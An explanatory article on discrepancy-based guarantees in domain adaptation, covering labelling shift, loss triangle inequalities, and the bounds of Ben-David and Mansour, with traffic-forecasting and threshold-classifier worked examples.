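# Bounding a model's error when the source and target domains are labelled differently: discrepancy-based guarantees

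## What is being guaranteed: two input distributions and two labelling functions

A discrepancy-based guarantee is a result in statistical learning theory that bounds the error of a model trained on data from one setting and used in another. Most of learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, in which case the error on a large held-out sample is a good estimate of the error in use. When the settings differ, that estimate can be badly wrong, and a guarantee has to account for the size of the difference. Settings can differ in which inputs occur and in which output is correct for a given input. These guarantees are named after the "discrepancy", which compares the inputs by measuring how much the disagreement between pairs of candidate models changes from one setting to the other.

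### A traffic forecaster and its two domains

In traffic forecasting, the same input can have different correct outputs in the source and target domains. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Domain Differential Equations into Graph Convolutional Networks to Lower Generalization Discrepancy*, trained traffic-speed forecasters on weekday data and tested them on weekend data. One of their data sets holds a year of readings from 323 sensors in Seattle, taken five minutes apart. A typical deep-learning forecaster uses the last twelve readings, an hour of traffic, to predict the speed at every sensor five minutes later. If the same hour of readings occurs on a Tuesday morning and a Saturday morning, the correct predictions can differ because commuters keep arriving and slow the traffic on the Tuesday but not on the Saturday.

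*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs paired with a labelling function, the rule that gives the correct output for each input. The training data come from the source domain, (S, f_S), and people use the model in the target domain, (T, f_T). In yes-or-no classification, the labelling function may take fractional values. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the cases with that input have the label 1.

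The learner picks its model h from a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that its designer fixes in advance, such as everything a network of a given architecture can compute. A loss L puts a number on the distance between two outputs. For speeds it might be the absolute difference in miles per hour; for classification it is often the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they agree. The expected loss between two functions h and g, on inputs from a distribution D, is then

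err_D(h, g) = the average of L(h(x), g(x)) over inputs x drawn from D.

The model's source error is err_S(h, f_S) and its target error is err_T(h, f_T). The definition also allows other pairings, which the proofs depend on. If h and h' are both hypotheses, err_D(h, h') is their average disagreement, which can be computed from unlabelled inputs. The mixed quantity err_S(h, f_T) is the model's error on weekday inputs labelled by the weekend rule. It usually can't be measured, but it is a useful intermediate quantity in the proofs.

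*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) adopts the usual version of the problem, in which the learner has labelled examples from the source domain but only unlabelled inputs from the target domain. Sun and colleagues work under a harsher condition, where their forecasters have no data from the target domain before the test.

### A change in the inputs and a change in the labelling

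One can write the distribution of labelled examples as p(x) p(y|x), the probability of an input times the probability of an output given that input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor moves. Under covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays put; in the notation above, S and T differ while f_S = f_T. Under concept shift p(y|x) changes, which means that f_S and f_T differ. ("Label shift", despite its name, is something else: the proportions of the outputs change while the inputs that go with each output keep their distribution.)

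*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with email. Moving a spam filter from one user's mailbox to another's changes the inputs but not the task. Only the task changes if the mailbox stays the same and the goal switches from detecting spam to detecting hoaxes.

The labelling can change by any amount without changing the inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* mentions the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which every label flips. A model with a source error of 0 then has a target error of 1, and no amount of unlabelled target data would reveal the problem. A guarantee for two labelling functions must therefore either include a term for the difference between them or assume that the difference is small. Mansour and colleagues accept that it "will need to be small for adaptation to be possible", and Ben-David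 and colleagues expect it to be small in practice and concentrate on the inputs. That expectation seems reasonable for spam, where users mostly agree, but much less safe for weekday and weekend traffic. Later research has kept the emphasis on inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which concerns prediction from tabular data, describes a large literature on shifts in the inputs and a limited one on shifts in the labelling. It adds that source data may offer little insight into the target when the labelling changes.

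Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or as a change in the labelling function depends partly on the model's inputs. The same work mentions missing variables whose distribution differs between source and target, and the day of the week is such a variable. Adding it to the forecaster's input allows a single labelling function to cover both domains, so the problem becomes one of covariate shift. This doesn't make the problem easier, because every source input now includes a weekday and every target input a weekend day, so the two distributions have no input in common.

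Sun and colleagues take the opposite extreme and assume that weekday and weekend inputs follow the same distribution, S = T, so that the domains differ only in their labelling. They split each labelling function into two parts. F describes how the speed at a sensor responds to the current state of its immediate neighbours, and is the same in both domains. G covers the longer history and the distant sensors, which reflect travel demand, and it changes between domains. The assumption of equal inputs is an idealisation, since weekends presumably have fewer jams, but it isolates the labelling change, which is useful for theory.

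### Target error and error change

A guarantee may limit the target error itself, err_T(h, f_T), or it may limit the error change,

| err_T(h, f_T) − err_S(h, f_S) |,

which is the distance between the error in use and the error in training conditions. These are easy to run together and they can rank models in opposite orders. Take a forecaster, with invented numbers, that is wrong by 9 miles per hour on average on weekdays and by 9.5 at weekends. Its error change is 0.5, which looks very robust, and its weekend forecasts are poor. Another forecaster is wrong by 3 on weekdays and by 5 at weekends. Its error change is four times as large, and anyone who needs a weekend forecast should prefer it. The absolute value also hides the direction, so a model that improves from 5 to 3 has the same error change as one that worsens from 3 to 5.

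The target error is at most the source error plus the error change, so a limit on the change and a measured source error together give a limit on the target error. A limit on the change alone does not guarantee that the model is accurate.

This distinction matters when reading the literature because the terminology blurs it. Sun and colleagues use "discrepancy" for the largest change in error between domains over a set of trained hypotheses, where each domain's error is measured against its own labels. "Labelled discrepancy" is a clearer name, since Mansour and colleagues had already used "discrepancy" for a comparison that involves no labels. The weekend error can be high even when the labelled discrepancy is low.

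### The simplest guarantee

Suppose for the moment that one labelling function f holds in both domains and that the loss never exceeds some number M. Then for any hypothesis h, as Mansour and colleagues show,

| err_T(h, f) − err_S(h, f) | ≤ M · L1(S, T),

where L1(S, T) is the sum over all inputs x of |T(x) − S(x)|, or the corresponding integral for continuous inputs. Mohri, in *Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the proof in three lines. Each error is a sum of losses weighted by the probability of the input, so the difference between them is the sum of (T(x) − S(x)) · L(h(x), f(x)). Replacing every term by its absolute value can only increase the total, and so can replacing every loss by M. What remains is M times the L1 distance.

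A small example shows how much those replacements cost. Sort traffic into three states, free-flowing, slow and jammed, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on weekdays and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at weekends. The L1 distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If speeds lie between 0 and 70 miles per hour, M is 70, and the bound permits an error change of 28 miles per hour. Now let the forecaster's average loss be 2 in free-flowing traffic, 5 in slow traffic and 8 in jams. Its error is 4.1 on weekdays and 3.2 at weekends, a change of 0.9. (Some of the slack is avoidable. The differences T(x) − S(x) sum to zero and the loss is never negative, so half the bound, 14 miles per hour, would also be valid. That is still far from 0.9.)

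Extending the bound to two labelling functions takes one more step, which Ben-David and colleagues carry out for classification, where M is 1. They pass from the source error to the target error by way of the mixed quantity err_S(h, f_T). Going from err_S(h, f_S) to err_S(h, f_T) changes only the labels, and costs at most the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over source inputs. Going from err_S(h, f_T) to err_T(h, f_T) changes only the inputs, and costs at most L1(S, T). One could equally travel through err_T(h, f_S), in which case the average runs over target inputs, and the smaller of the two averages may stand in the result:

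err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + L1(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

The last term is the labelling gap. If S = T, as Sun and colleagues assume, the L1 term is zero and the labelling gap must account for all of any increase in error. If the inputs include the day of the week, the labelling gap is zero but the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, which makes the bound useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Tian (2024), in a lecture on the same result, also compares the trained model with the best model in the hypothesis class for the target domain. The L1 distance and the labelling gap then count twice, once for each model.

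### Why the L1 distance is too coarse

The distance is also hard to measure, which is a more serious problem than looseness in a made-up example. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, cite a result by Batu and colleagues that some pairs of distributions over n possible inputs are at least 1/3 apart, yet samples smaller than about n^(2/3) will very probably fail to distinguish them. For real-valued inputs such as speeds, n is infinite, and no fixed sample size is enough.

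The distance also depends on differences that would not affect any sensible model. Kifer and colleagues point out that two distributions can be 0.2 apart even if they differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. One can build essentially such a pair by spreading speeds evenly over a scale from 0 to 1 for the first distribution, then forming the second by removing every value with a 5 in the ninth decimal place and sharing its probability, a tenth of the total, among the remaining values. With M at 70, the L1 bound would then allow the error to change by 14 miles per hour because of a digit that no road sensor records.

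The remedy is to consider only differences that could affect the error of a hypothesis h in H. Under the 0-1 loss, let a be the region of inputs where h and f disagree. The source error is S(a) and the target error is T(a), so the error changes by |S(a) − T(a)|, regardless of how the distributions differ elsewhere. The region a is unknown because f is unknown. But if f is in H, then a is one of the regions where two members of H disagree, so the error change is at most the largest value of |S(a) − T(a)| over all such regions.

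Suppose H consists of rules of the form "predict a jam if the upstream speed is below c", for some cut-off c. Two such rules disagree exactly on the speeds between their cut-offs, so only intervals matter. In the ninth-decimal example, the two distributions give any interval the same probability to within one part in a billion, so the distance that matters for this class is almost zero even though the L1 distance is 0.2.

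Using this smaller distance depends on the assumption that f belongs to H, or lies close to it. If f is more complicated than any hypothesis in H, the region where h errs may fall outside the collection of regions used to define the distance, and the guarantee then needs an extra term. A richer H makes the assumption more plausible, but it also enlarges the collection, which raises the distance towards L1.

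### Where the idea came from

Kifer and colleagues were working on a different problem, detecting changes in the distribution of a data stream by comparing a reference window with a recent one. They proposed measuring change only over a family A of sets that the user cares about, and called the result the A-distance; Mansour and colleagues trace the same notion to a 1996 book by Devroye and colleagues. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, took the sets from the hypothesis class and bounded the target error. In that paper a domain is only a distribution over inputs, and both domains share one labelling rule. In 2008 Crammer and colleagues studied the case that resembles the traffic assumption, in which several sources share an input distribution but each has its own labelling function. The 2010 paper made the labelling function part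 of the domain, which allowed the two domains to have different rules. Mansour and colleagues replaced the probability of a region with the expected loss between two hypotheses. This gave the discrepancy and made the measure applicable to regression; under the 0-1 loss it equals the A-distance over regions where hypotheses disagree, apart from a factor of 2 in the earlier papers' definition. Many variants have followed, and in the survey by Redko and colleagues, every bound that uses a discrepancy also contains a term that nobody can estimate from the data the learner is assumed to have.

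## Check whether the loss satisfies the triangle inequality

The L1 bound for a single labelling function holds for any bounded loss, but discrepancy-based guarantees usually also require the loss to satisfy the triangle inequality. The discrepancy compares hypotheses with one another, whereas an error compares a hypothesis with a labelling function. Proofs usually connect the two through another hypothesis k, using the assumption that the loss between a hypothesis h and a labelling function f is at most the loss between h and k plus the loss between k and f. Squared error and cross-entropy, two of the most common training losses, do not satisfy this inequality.

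The loss to check is the one that measures error in the guarantee, which need not be the training loss. The bounds hold for any h in H, however it was chosen, so one can train a classifier with cross-entropy and bound its 0-1 error, or train a forecaster with squared error and bound its absolute error in miles per hour. This is often the easiest solution when the training loss fails the triangle inequality, but it doesn't suit someone who cares mainly about rare large misses, which squared error penalises heavily.

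### The inequality and its reverse form

A loss satisfies the triangle inequality if, for any three outputs a, b and c,

L(a, c) ≤ L(a, b) + L(b, c).

If the loss satisfies the triangle inequality for every triple of outputs, it does so at each input x for the values h(x), k(x) and g(x). Averaging over inputs from a single distribution D then gives err_D(h, g) ≤ err_D(h, k) + err_D(k, g). The labelling-gap bound in the previous section relies on this inequality.

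The reverse form gives a lower limit instead of an upper one:

L(a, c) ≥ L(a, b) − L(b, c).

A bound on the change in error needs both forms, because it must bound one domain's error from above and the other's from below. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) assumes both in its proof of such a bound. If the loss is symmetric, meaning L(a, b) = L(b, a), the second assumption is redundant. The triangle inequality gives L(a, b) ≤ L(a, c) + L(c, b), and moving L(c, b) to the left and swapping its arguments gives L(a, b) − L(b, c) ≤ L(a, c). Mansour and colleagues therefore assume only symmetry and the triangle inequality, as do Wang and Mao (2022) in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

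A loss that satisfies the triangle inequality can still violate the reverse triangle inequality if it is not symmetric. Suppose a traffic agency counts each mile per hour of overestimated speed three times and each mile per hour of underestimated speed once. This loss satisfies the triangle inequality, but suppose the forecast and the true speed are both 50 and the intermediate value is 40. The loss of 50 against 40 is 30, and the loss of 40 against 50 is 10. The reverse inequality would require the loss of 50 against 50 to be at least the difference, 20, but it is zero.

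### Which losses pass

| Loss | Triangle inequality | Factor α in the relaxed inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | holds | 1 |
| 0-1 loss | holds | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error within one output vector | holds | 1 |
| Squared error | fails | 2 |
| Cross-entropy | fails | none in general; 2/γ if every probability is at least γ |

Absolute error satisfies the triangle inequality. Since a − c = (a − b) + (b − c), and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, |a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c|.

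The 0-1 loss satisfies the triangle inequality, ℓ(a, c) ≤ ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c), for any number of classes. If a and c are equal, the left side is zero and the inequality holds. If they differ, b cannot equal both, so at least one term on the right is 1. The inequality also holds for labelling functions with fractional values, because the expected 0-1 loss is then an absolute error. For example, where the labelling function's value is 0.7, a hypothesis that predicts 1 is wrong 30% of the time, which is |1 − 0.7|.

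Squared error fails on the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, and the two steps through 1 cost 1 each. Expanding the square shows when this happens:

(a − c)² = (a − b)² + (b − c)² + 2(a − b)(b − c).

The last term is positive exactly when b lies strictly between a and c. Trying a few triples can therefore mislead, because any triple with b at or beyond one of the ends will pass. After averaging over inputs, everything depends on the sign of the average cross term. (If H is convex and k is the hypothesis in H closest to g, that average is never negative, which is the projection inequality.)

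Cross-entropy compares label probabilities p with predicted probabilities q, and equals the sum over classes of p_i ln(1/q_i). It isn't symmetric, and a prediction of 50% scored against itself has a loss of 0.69 instead of zero. It also fails the triangle inequality. Suppose the label gives a jam a probability of 1, the intermediate function gives it 0.5, and the prediction gives it 0.01. The direct loss is ln 100, or 4.61, which is more than the 3.00 total for the two steps (0.69 and 2.31). In *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021) make this failure one of their main objections to the bounds of Mansour and colleagues, since practitioners rarely train classifiers with any other loss.

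Their own bound avoids the triangle inequality and needs only a loss that never exceeds some maximum M. Wang and Mao obtain a version of it on the original inputs:

| err_T(h, f_T) − err_S(h, f_S) | ≤ (M/√2) · √(KL of the inputs + average KL of the labelling).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is infinite if an outcome has positive probability in the target domain but zero probability in the source domain. The right-hand side is therefore infinite if the two labelling functions are deterministic and disagree on even a small share of target inputs. For a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, Wang and Mao can replace the labelling divergence with the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that a single hypothesis in H can reach. λ is also unknown without target labels, but it is finite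 for a bounded loss, which seems to be the main benefit of the triangle inequality when the labelling changes.

### Two kinds of root-mean-square error

The square root of squared error satisfies the triangle inequality. With outputs 0, 1 and 2, for example, the loss between 0 and 2 becomes 2, which equals the sum of the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2. But "root-mean-square error" can refer to two quantities, and only one of them is a loss in the sense used so far.

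Suppose a forecaster predicts the speed at all 323 Seattle sensors at once. The loss on a single forecast can be the square root of the mean squared error across the sensors. This is an ordinary loss because it depends only on two output vectors, and err_D is its average over inputs. The loss satisfies the triangle inequality because it is the Euclidean distance between the vectors times a constant. With only one sensor, it is the absolute error.

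The other kind averages the squared errors over all inputs as well and takes a single root at the end:

‖h − g‖_D = √( average of (h(x) − g(x))² over x drawn from D ).

A test-set figure that pools every sensor and time step is of this kind. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. Let A = ‖h − k‖_D and B = ‖k − g‖_D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average cross term in the expansion above by 2AB, so ‖h − g‖_D² ≤ A² + 2AB + B² = (A + B)².

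The pooled root-mean-square error is a norm, a measure of the length of a whole function, and not an expected loss. If a forecaster is exact on half of its inputs and wrong by 10 on the other half, its average error is 5 but its pooled root-mean-square error is 7.07. Proofs that treat an error as a probability-weighted sum of losses therefore don't apply, and their conclusions can be false. Suppose a forecaster is exact except in a kind of snowstorm that never occurs in the source domain and accounts for 1% of target inputs, where it is wrong by 70 miles per hour. The L1 distance between the domains is 0.02, so the simple bound would allow the error to change by at most 0.02 × 70 = 1.4, but the pooled error rises from 0 to 7. A proof that uses the norm can avoid this problem by comparing the distributions in squared error and taking roots afterwards.

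### A relaxed inequality for squared error

Squared error does satisfy a weaker condition, the relaxed triangle inequality:

L(a, c) ≤ α ( L(a, b) + L(b, c) ), with α at least 1.

For squared error α = 2 suffices. Write u for a − b and v for b − c. Since (u − v)² cannot be negative, 2uv is at most u² + v². Substituting this for the cross term gives

(a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)².

No smaller factor works for every triple, because the outputs 0, 1 and 2 make the two sides of the inequality equal. The reverse triangle inequality also weakens, to L(a, c) ≥ L(a, b)/α − L(b, c).

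The factor need not fall equally on both terms. For any positive t, the square of √t·u − v/√t is also non-negative, so 2uv ≤ tu² + v²/t and

(a − c)² ≤ (1 + t)(a − b)² + (1 + 1/t)(b − c)².

Setting t = 1 gives back the factor of 2, but a different t gives a tighter bound if one of the terms is much larger than the other. Suppose the mean squared error is 1 between h and k and 25 between k and g. With α = 2, the bound on the error between h and g is 52. With t = 5, it is 6 × 1 + 1.2 × 25 = 36. This is the smallest bound any t can give, and it equals (1 + 5)², the bound from the triangle inequality for the norm. In general the best t is B/A, the ratio of the root mean squared errors. With that choice, the adjustable bound is as tight as the norm's and is still stated in terms of ordinary expected losses.

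Crammer, Kearns and Wortman introduced the relaxed inequality to this literature in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, a 2006 conference paper on sources with different labelling functions. They wanted to know, for example, which web users' browsing records would help to learn one user's interests. Their proof compares the model with that user's labelling function by way of each other user's labelling function, so it needs some form of triangle inequality. They stated the inequality for expected losses and required it only within a class of functions that contains the labelling functions and the hypotheses. They used the word "disparity" rather than "distance" because some of their losses are not distances. (The paper's lemma for squared error has a misprint. The last term should be the error between the third function and the second, as it is in the proof.) In the 2008 journal version, Crammer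 and colleagues describe these approximate inequalities as a key component of the theory. The same condition appears as the "β-inequality" in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012).

The factor appears each time a proof introduces an intermediate function, so it can compound. The next section shows its effect on a full bound.

Crammer and colleagues knew of no α that covers all probability densities for the log loss, a form of cross-entropy. The jam example shows that none exists even for yes-or-no outcomes. If the intermediate function gives a jam a probability of s instead of 0.5, the direct loss divided by the sum of the losses for the two steps approaches 1/s as the final prediction shrinks towards zero. This ratio has no upper limit because s can be arbitrarily small. For distributions over finitely many outcomes, each with a probability of at least γ, Crammer and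 colleagues obtain α = 2/γ. At γ = 0.01 the factor is 200, which is too large for most purposes.

### Lipschitz losses

Another way round the problem is to limit how fast the loss can change. Mansour and colleagues call a loss σ-admissible if, for any two hypotheses h and h', any input x and any label y,

| L(h(x), y) − L(h'(x), y) | ≤ σ | h(x) − h'(x) |.

Such a loss is also called Lipschitz in its first argument. Absolute error has σ = 1 by the reverse triangle inequality. The hinge loss, which grows in proportion to how far a classifier's answer falls short of a set margin, also has σ = 1.

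Squared error has σ = 4M if all outputs and labels lie within M of zero (M now bounds the outputs and labels, not the loss). This is because (a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y), and the second factor is at most 4M in absolute value. Moving the zero point can reduce σ. For example, speeds between 0 and 70 miles per hour give M = 70 and σ = 280, but measuring them from the midpoint, 35, halves σ to 140 without changing any error.

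Squared error is symmetric, so the same constant limits the effect of changing the label:

err_D(h, f_T) ≤ err_D(h, f_S) + 4M · (average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over D).

Unlike the relaxed inequality, the Lipschitz bound does not multiply the first error, but the amount it adds for a labelling change depends on the range of outputs. Which bound is tighter depends on how the labels differ. With σ = 140, if a model has a squared error of 9 against the source labels and the target labels differ by 3 everywhere, the relaxed inequality with α = 2 limits the error against the target labels to 36, and the Lipschitz bound limits it to 429. If the model's squared error is instead 100 and the labels differ by 50 on 1% of inputs, the labelling gap is 25 in squared error but only 0.5 in absolute error. The relaxed inequality then gives 250, or 225 with the best t, and the Lipschitz bound gives 170. The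 Lipschitz bound is better suited to rare, large labelling changes, at least when the model is not very accurate on the source labels.

*Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) contains a similar argument for the labelled discrepancy. It replaces the true labels in both domains with the outputs of one hypothesis h_0, which adds to the bound the Lipschitz constant times the average distance between those outputs and the labels. The argument does not require the loss to satisfy a triangle inequality.

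Mansour and colleagues use admissibility to compare two trained models. They consider a kernel method, which fits a function by minimising squared error plus a penalty on the function's size, and imagine training it once on the source sample and once on a target sample with target labels. If f_T belongs to H, the losses of the two models at any input differ by at most

(2κM/r) · ( κδ + √(κ²δ² + 4r·disc) ).

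Here r is the penalty weight, κ² is an upper bound on the kernel, disc is the discrepancy between the two input samples, and δ is the root-mean-square difference between f_S and f_T on the source sample. If the discrepancy is zero, the bound becomes 4κ²Mδ/r, which is proportional to the labelling difference δ and becomes loose when the penalty is weak.

Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the prediction only if the predicted probabilities stay away from zero. According to *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021), if every probability is at least δ, the Lipschitz constant is 1/(δ ln 2), or about 144 for δ = 0.01. The loss is much less sensitive to the labels, because for a fixed prediction cross-entropy is linear in the label probabilities. Moving all the label probability from one class to another changes the loss by at most ln(1/δ), or 4.6 for the same δ. Nguyen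 and colleagues describe an easy way to impose this minimum by shrinking all the predicted probabilities by a common factor and adding the same small constant to each. This leaves the most probable class unchanged, but the guarantee then applies to the adjusted model.

*How does the Combined Risk Affect the Performance of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) offers a third option for the margin loss, which penalises correct answers that score too little above the alternatives. This loss fails the triangle inequality but meets a weaker condition that is enough to bound the target error.

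### The discrepancy has its own triangle inequality

Papers in this field often justify a step "by the triangle inequality" when they mean a different one. The discrepancy between two input distributions is

disc(S, T) = the maximum over h and h' in H of | err_S(h, h') − err_T(h, h') |,

and for any third distribution U,

disc(S, T) ≤ disc(S, U) + disc(U, T).

Mansour and colleagues note that this holds "regardless of the loss function used". *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives a short proof for the classification version and remarks that many authors use the result without proof. For fixed h and h', adding and subtracting err_U(h, h') inside the absolute value splits the expression into two differences. The errors are real numbers, so the absolute value of the sum of these differences is at most the sum of their absolute values. Taking the maximum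 over h and h' finishes the proof. The argument requires only that the loss produce real-valued errors, so it also works for squared error.

This inequality lets a researcher change the distribution while keeping the pair of functions fixed. It can therefore be used to pass from a sample to the distribution it was drawn from, as *Regularized Transport Weights* (2026) does for a pool of target inputs. The triangle inequality for the loss lets a researcher change the functions while keeping the distribution fixed. A bound on the target error usually needs both inequalities.

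With linear predictors and squared error, a discrepancy bound can fail even when the discrepancy is zero. Amoukou and colleagues reweight source data to resemble the target, and they show that for this class the discrepancy vanishes once the averages of all products of two input features match across the two domains. Their bound limits the change in error to the discrepancy plus the joint error, but they state it only for losses that satisfy the triangle inequality. This restriction is necessary, and squared error violates it. Suppose S = T, so that the discrepancy is zero, and the correct speed is 30 on every weekday input and 50 on every weekend input. A constant forecast of 30 has a squared error of 0 on weekdays and 400 at weekends. The best single forecast for both is 40, with a joint error of 100 + 100 = 200, so the error changes by twice what the bound would allow. Under absolute error,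 the change and the joint error are both 20, so the bound holds.

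## Derive the bound on target error

Computing err_T(h, f_T) requires target labels, so without them a guarantee has to bound it by other quantities. The two classical bounds both use another hypothesis k from H, and they differ mainly in the choice of k. Until the subsection on squared error, the loss is a metric loss such as the 0-1 loss or absolute error.

### The discrepancy and the joint error

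As in the previous section, the discrepancy disc(S, T) is the largest difference between S and T in the expected disagreement of any two hypotheses in H. It depends on H as well as on the inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes two extremes for a closely related distance, and both also apply to the discrepancy. If H contains only the classifiers "always 0" and "always 1", any two hypotheses disagree everywhere or nowhere, so the discrepancy is zero for any S and T. If H contains every classifier, the discrepancy under the 0-1 loss is the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance.

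The joint error measures how well a single hypothesis can do in both domains:

λ = the minimum over k in H of err_S(k, f_S) + err_T(k, f_T).

The difference between the labelling functions enters the bound through λ, which is large if f_S and f_T conflict on inputs that are common in both domains, or if H is too simple to fit either function. Adding hypotheses to H cannot increase λ or decrease the discrepancy. The proof requires only that h belongs to H, so H need not be the class the learner searched. A larger class gives a tighter bound if it lowers λ by more than it raises the discrepancy.

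### Source error plus discrepancy plus joint error

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + disc(S, T) + λ.

For the proof, let k be a hypothesis that attains λ.

1. err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_T(h, k) + err_T(k, f_T), by the triangle inequality on target inputs.
2. err_T(h, k) ≤ err_S(h, k) + disc(S, T), by the definition of the discrepancy, since h and k are both in H.
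3. err_S(h, k) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + err_S(k, f_S), by the triangle inequality on source inputs and the symmetry of the loss.

Putting line 3 into line 2, and the result into line 1, gives

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + disc(S, T) + err_S(k, f_S) + err_T(k, f_T),

and the last two terms add up to λ. (Papers on classification often write the discrepancy as half of a distance called d_HΔH.)

Amoukou and colleagues then repeat the argument with the two domains swapped. Neither the discrepancy nor λ changes under the swap, so the source error is also at most the target error plus disc(S, T) + λ. Together the two directions bound the error change:

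| err_T(h, f_T) − err_S(h, f_S) | ≤ disc(S, T) + λ.

Line 3 is often the loose step because it covers the worst case, in which h and k never make the same mistake. If h and k are the same function, the left side is zero, but the right side is twice that function's source error.

### The bound of Mansour and colleagues

Mansour and colleagues avoid this waste by never comparing h with f_S. Let k_S be the hypothesis in H with the lowest source error and k_T the one with the lowest target error. Their Theorem 8 is

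err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_T(k_T, f_T) + err_S(h, k_S) + disc(S, T) + err_S(k_S, k_T).

The proof has the same shape as before, with k_T in place of k:

1. err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_T(h, k_T) + err_T(k_T, f_T), by the triangle inequality on target inputs.
2. err_T(h, k_T) ≤ err_S(h, k_T) + disc(S, T), by the definition of the discrepancy.
3. err_S(h, k_T) ≤ err_S(h, k_S) + err_S(k_S, k_T), by the triangle inequality on source inputs.

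The proof in the paper is slightly different. It applies the triangle inequality twice on target inputs, first through k_S and then through k_T, and uses the discrepancy only for the pair h and k_S. The last term is then err_T(k_S, k_T) instead of the theorem's err_S(k_S, k_T). Both bounds are correct, so one may use the smaller.

The only term that contains a labelling function is err_T(k_T, f_T), the lowest target error that any model in H can achieve. The other three terms therefore bound the regret, which is the amount by which h's target error exceeds this minimum. The labelling functions still affect those three terms because they determine k_S and k_T.

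### A worked example with thresholds

Let H be the set of threshold classifiers that output 1 for inputs above some t and 0 otherwise. S is uniform on [0, 1] and T is uniform on [0.2, 1]. The source labelling function f_S is 1 on (0.5, 0.9], the target labelling function f_T is 1 on (0.6, 0.9], and both are 0 elsewhere. The model h has threshold 0.5, and the loss is the 0-1 loss.

Two threshold classifiers disagree exactly on the interval between their thresholds. Within [0.2, 1], an interval of length ℓ has probability ℓ under S and 1.25ℓ under T, so the difference is at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The interval from 0 to 0.2 also gives a difference of 0.2, since it has probability 0.2 under S and zero under T. An interval that straddles 0.2 gives no larger difference, because its part below 0.2 is more probable under S and its part above is more probable under T, so the discrepancy is 0.2.

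| Quantity | Where the functions disagree | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of h | (0.9, 1] | 0.1 |
| Target error of h | (0.5, 0.6] and (0.9, 1] | 0.25 |
| Best source error (threshold 0.5) | (0.9, 1] | 0.1 |
| Best target error (threshold 0.6) | (0.9, 1] | 0.125 |
| Disagreement of thresholds 0.5 and 0.6 on S | (0.5, 0.6] | 0.1 |
| Disagreement of thresholds 0.5 and 0.6 on T | (0.5, 0.6] | 0.125 |
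| Joint error (threshold 0.6) | 0.2 on S plus 0.125 on T | 0.325 |

The model is the best source hypothesis, so err_S(h, k_S) = 0. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.125 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.425, or 0.45 with the last term from their proof. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.325 = 0.625. The true target error is 0.25.

In this example the threshold 0.6 attains both the best target error and the joint error, so the two proofs use the same k and we can compare their slack line by line. Line 1 adds none, because 0.125 + 0.125 equals the target error. Line 2 allows the disagreement between h and k to grow by 0.2, but it grows only from 0.1 to 0.125, which accounts for all 0.175 of the slack in the 0.425 bound. In the proof of Ben-David and colleagues, line 3 then replaces the disagreement on S, 0.1, with the sum of two source errors, 0.1 + 0.2. This adds another 0.2 of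 slack and raises the bound to 0.625.

### When each bound is tighter

Mansour and colleagues illustrate the gap with an extreme case in which H contains a single hypothesis h and both domains share one labelling function f. The discrepancy is then zero, because h never disagrees with itself. Their own bound reduces to err_T(h, f). The bound of Ben-David and colleagues becomes 2·err_S(h, f) + err_T(h, f), which is three times the target error if h does equally well in both domains, and more than three times if the source error is the larger. (The paper prints this last condition the wrong way round.)

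The factor of 3 arises because the bound counts three errors against a labelling function: the source error of h, the source error of k and the target error of k. It can arise without such an odd class. Suppose the domains are identical and the model is the best hypothesis in H, with an error of 0.2. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is then 0.6, although there has been no shift. If the model's error were 0.34, the bound would exceed 1 and rule nothing out. With an error of 0.2, the theorem of Mansour and colleagues gives 0.2, which is the true error. But in both cases their theorem is exact only because one of its terms is the target error that the user wanted to know.

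More generally, their bound is never larger than the other if the same hypothesis k is best in both domains, so that k_S = k_T = k. In that case k also attains the joint error, and we only need to compare err_S(h, k) in their bound with err_S(h, f_S) + err_S(k, f_S) in the other. By the triangle inequality, the first is at most the second.

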